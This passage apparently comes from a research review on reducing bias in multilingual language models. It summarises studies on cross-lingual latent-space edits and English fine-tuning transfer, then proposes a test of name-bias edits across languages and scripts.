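For newer models, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* that an internal edit made in English barely helped in other languages. They suspected that the model, Aya Expanse 8B, stored sentences with the same meaning in different places depending on the language. They trained a small network to compress each sentence's vector to 128 numbers, then use those numbers to reconstruct both the original vector and the vector of a translation. This pushes translations towards the same compressed form.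 The table shows the distance from a neutral score, in percentage points, for a method that repeatedly trains a classifier to recognise a group and removes the direction the classifier uses. All the edits were made in English.

| Test language | No edit | Edit to the model's own vectors | Edit in the shared space |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| French | 16.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 |
| German | 11.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
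| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.7 | 5.8 |

The shared space clearly helped on this measure, but compression can discard information that the model needs. A model that chose at random would get a perfect score of 0. The test is small, with three samples of 40 sentence pairs per language for each type of bias.

Some of the pairs swap names. The English test compares Greg with Cynthia as a successful marijuana entrepreneur, the German test uses Gregor and Magdalena, and the Dutch test uses Julian and Fleur. But Peng and colleagues don't report separate results for names, and all four languages use Latin letters. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports a similar advantage for edits in an aligned space when reducing political bias. Edits calculated separately for each language worked unevenly, mainly in Asian languages with little training data.

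Further training in English can also reduce bias in other languages, but it has drawbacks. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) trained several models on English text designed to counter bias and tested them in up to 19 other languages. Supervised fine-tuning on 95,000 examples reduced bias on nearly all the tests. Preference training on 1,100 examples reduced it consistently only for the two Aya models. The benefit was generally smaller in languages with less training data, such as Maltese and Catalan.

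After the supervised fine-tuning, the models answered knowledge questions less accurately and more often replied in the wrong language. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore recommend reducing bias in the language where people will use the model. Their tests mostly measure stereotypes about groups, so it is unknown whether name effects would shrink by the same amount.

### The missing test on names and scripts

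No one appears to have published a test of an internal edit on ordinary names in several languages or scripts. Veselovsky and colleagues found that a vector for cultural context worked across languages, so an edit for names could plausibly do the same. But if a model uses different tokens for the Thai and Latin spellings of Somchai, an edit derived from one spelling may not work on the other.

Gender would be the easiest place to start, because most languages have typical men's and women's names. Race is harder because a direction that separates Black and white American names has no obvious connection to Turkish names in Dutch or caste surnames in India. Researchers would have to find a new direction for each country's groups.

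The Japanese résumé study provides suitable résumés and names, which researchers could show in Japanese characters, in Latin letters or in both. They would run an open model on the résumés in Japanese and English, once without an edit, once with a direction found from English names and once with a direction found from Japanese names. If the size of the gap between men's and women's names is *G₀* without an edit, *G_E* with the English direction and *G_J* with the Japanese one, then

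T = (G₀ − G_E) / (G₀ − G_J)

measures how much of the achievable reduction carries over. For example, if the gap is 6 points without an edit, 4 with the English direction and 1 with the Japanese one, *T* is 0.4. The calculation is useful only if the Japanese direction clearly reduces the gap.

The researchers should also try a random direction, to check whether disturbing the vectors in any way would have the same effect. They should report acceptance rates and accuracy in each language. In Spanish or Hebrew, they would also need to count grammatical errors, since a model that can't use gender may choose the wrong endings. For the same reason, a developer should switch the edit off for translation, where the model may need Gloria's name to choose the feminine "Entwicklerin".
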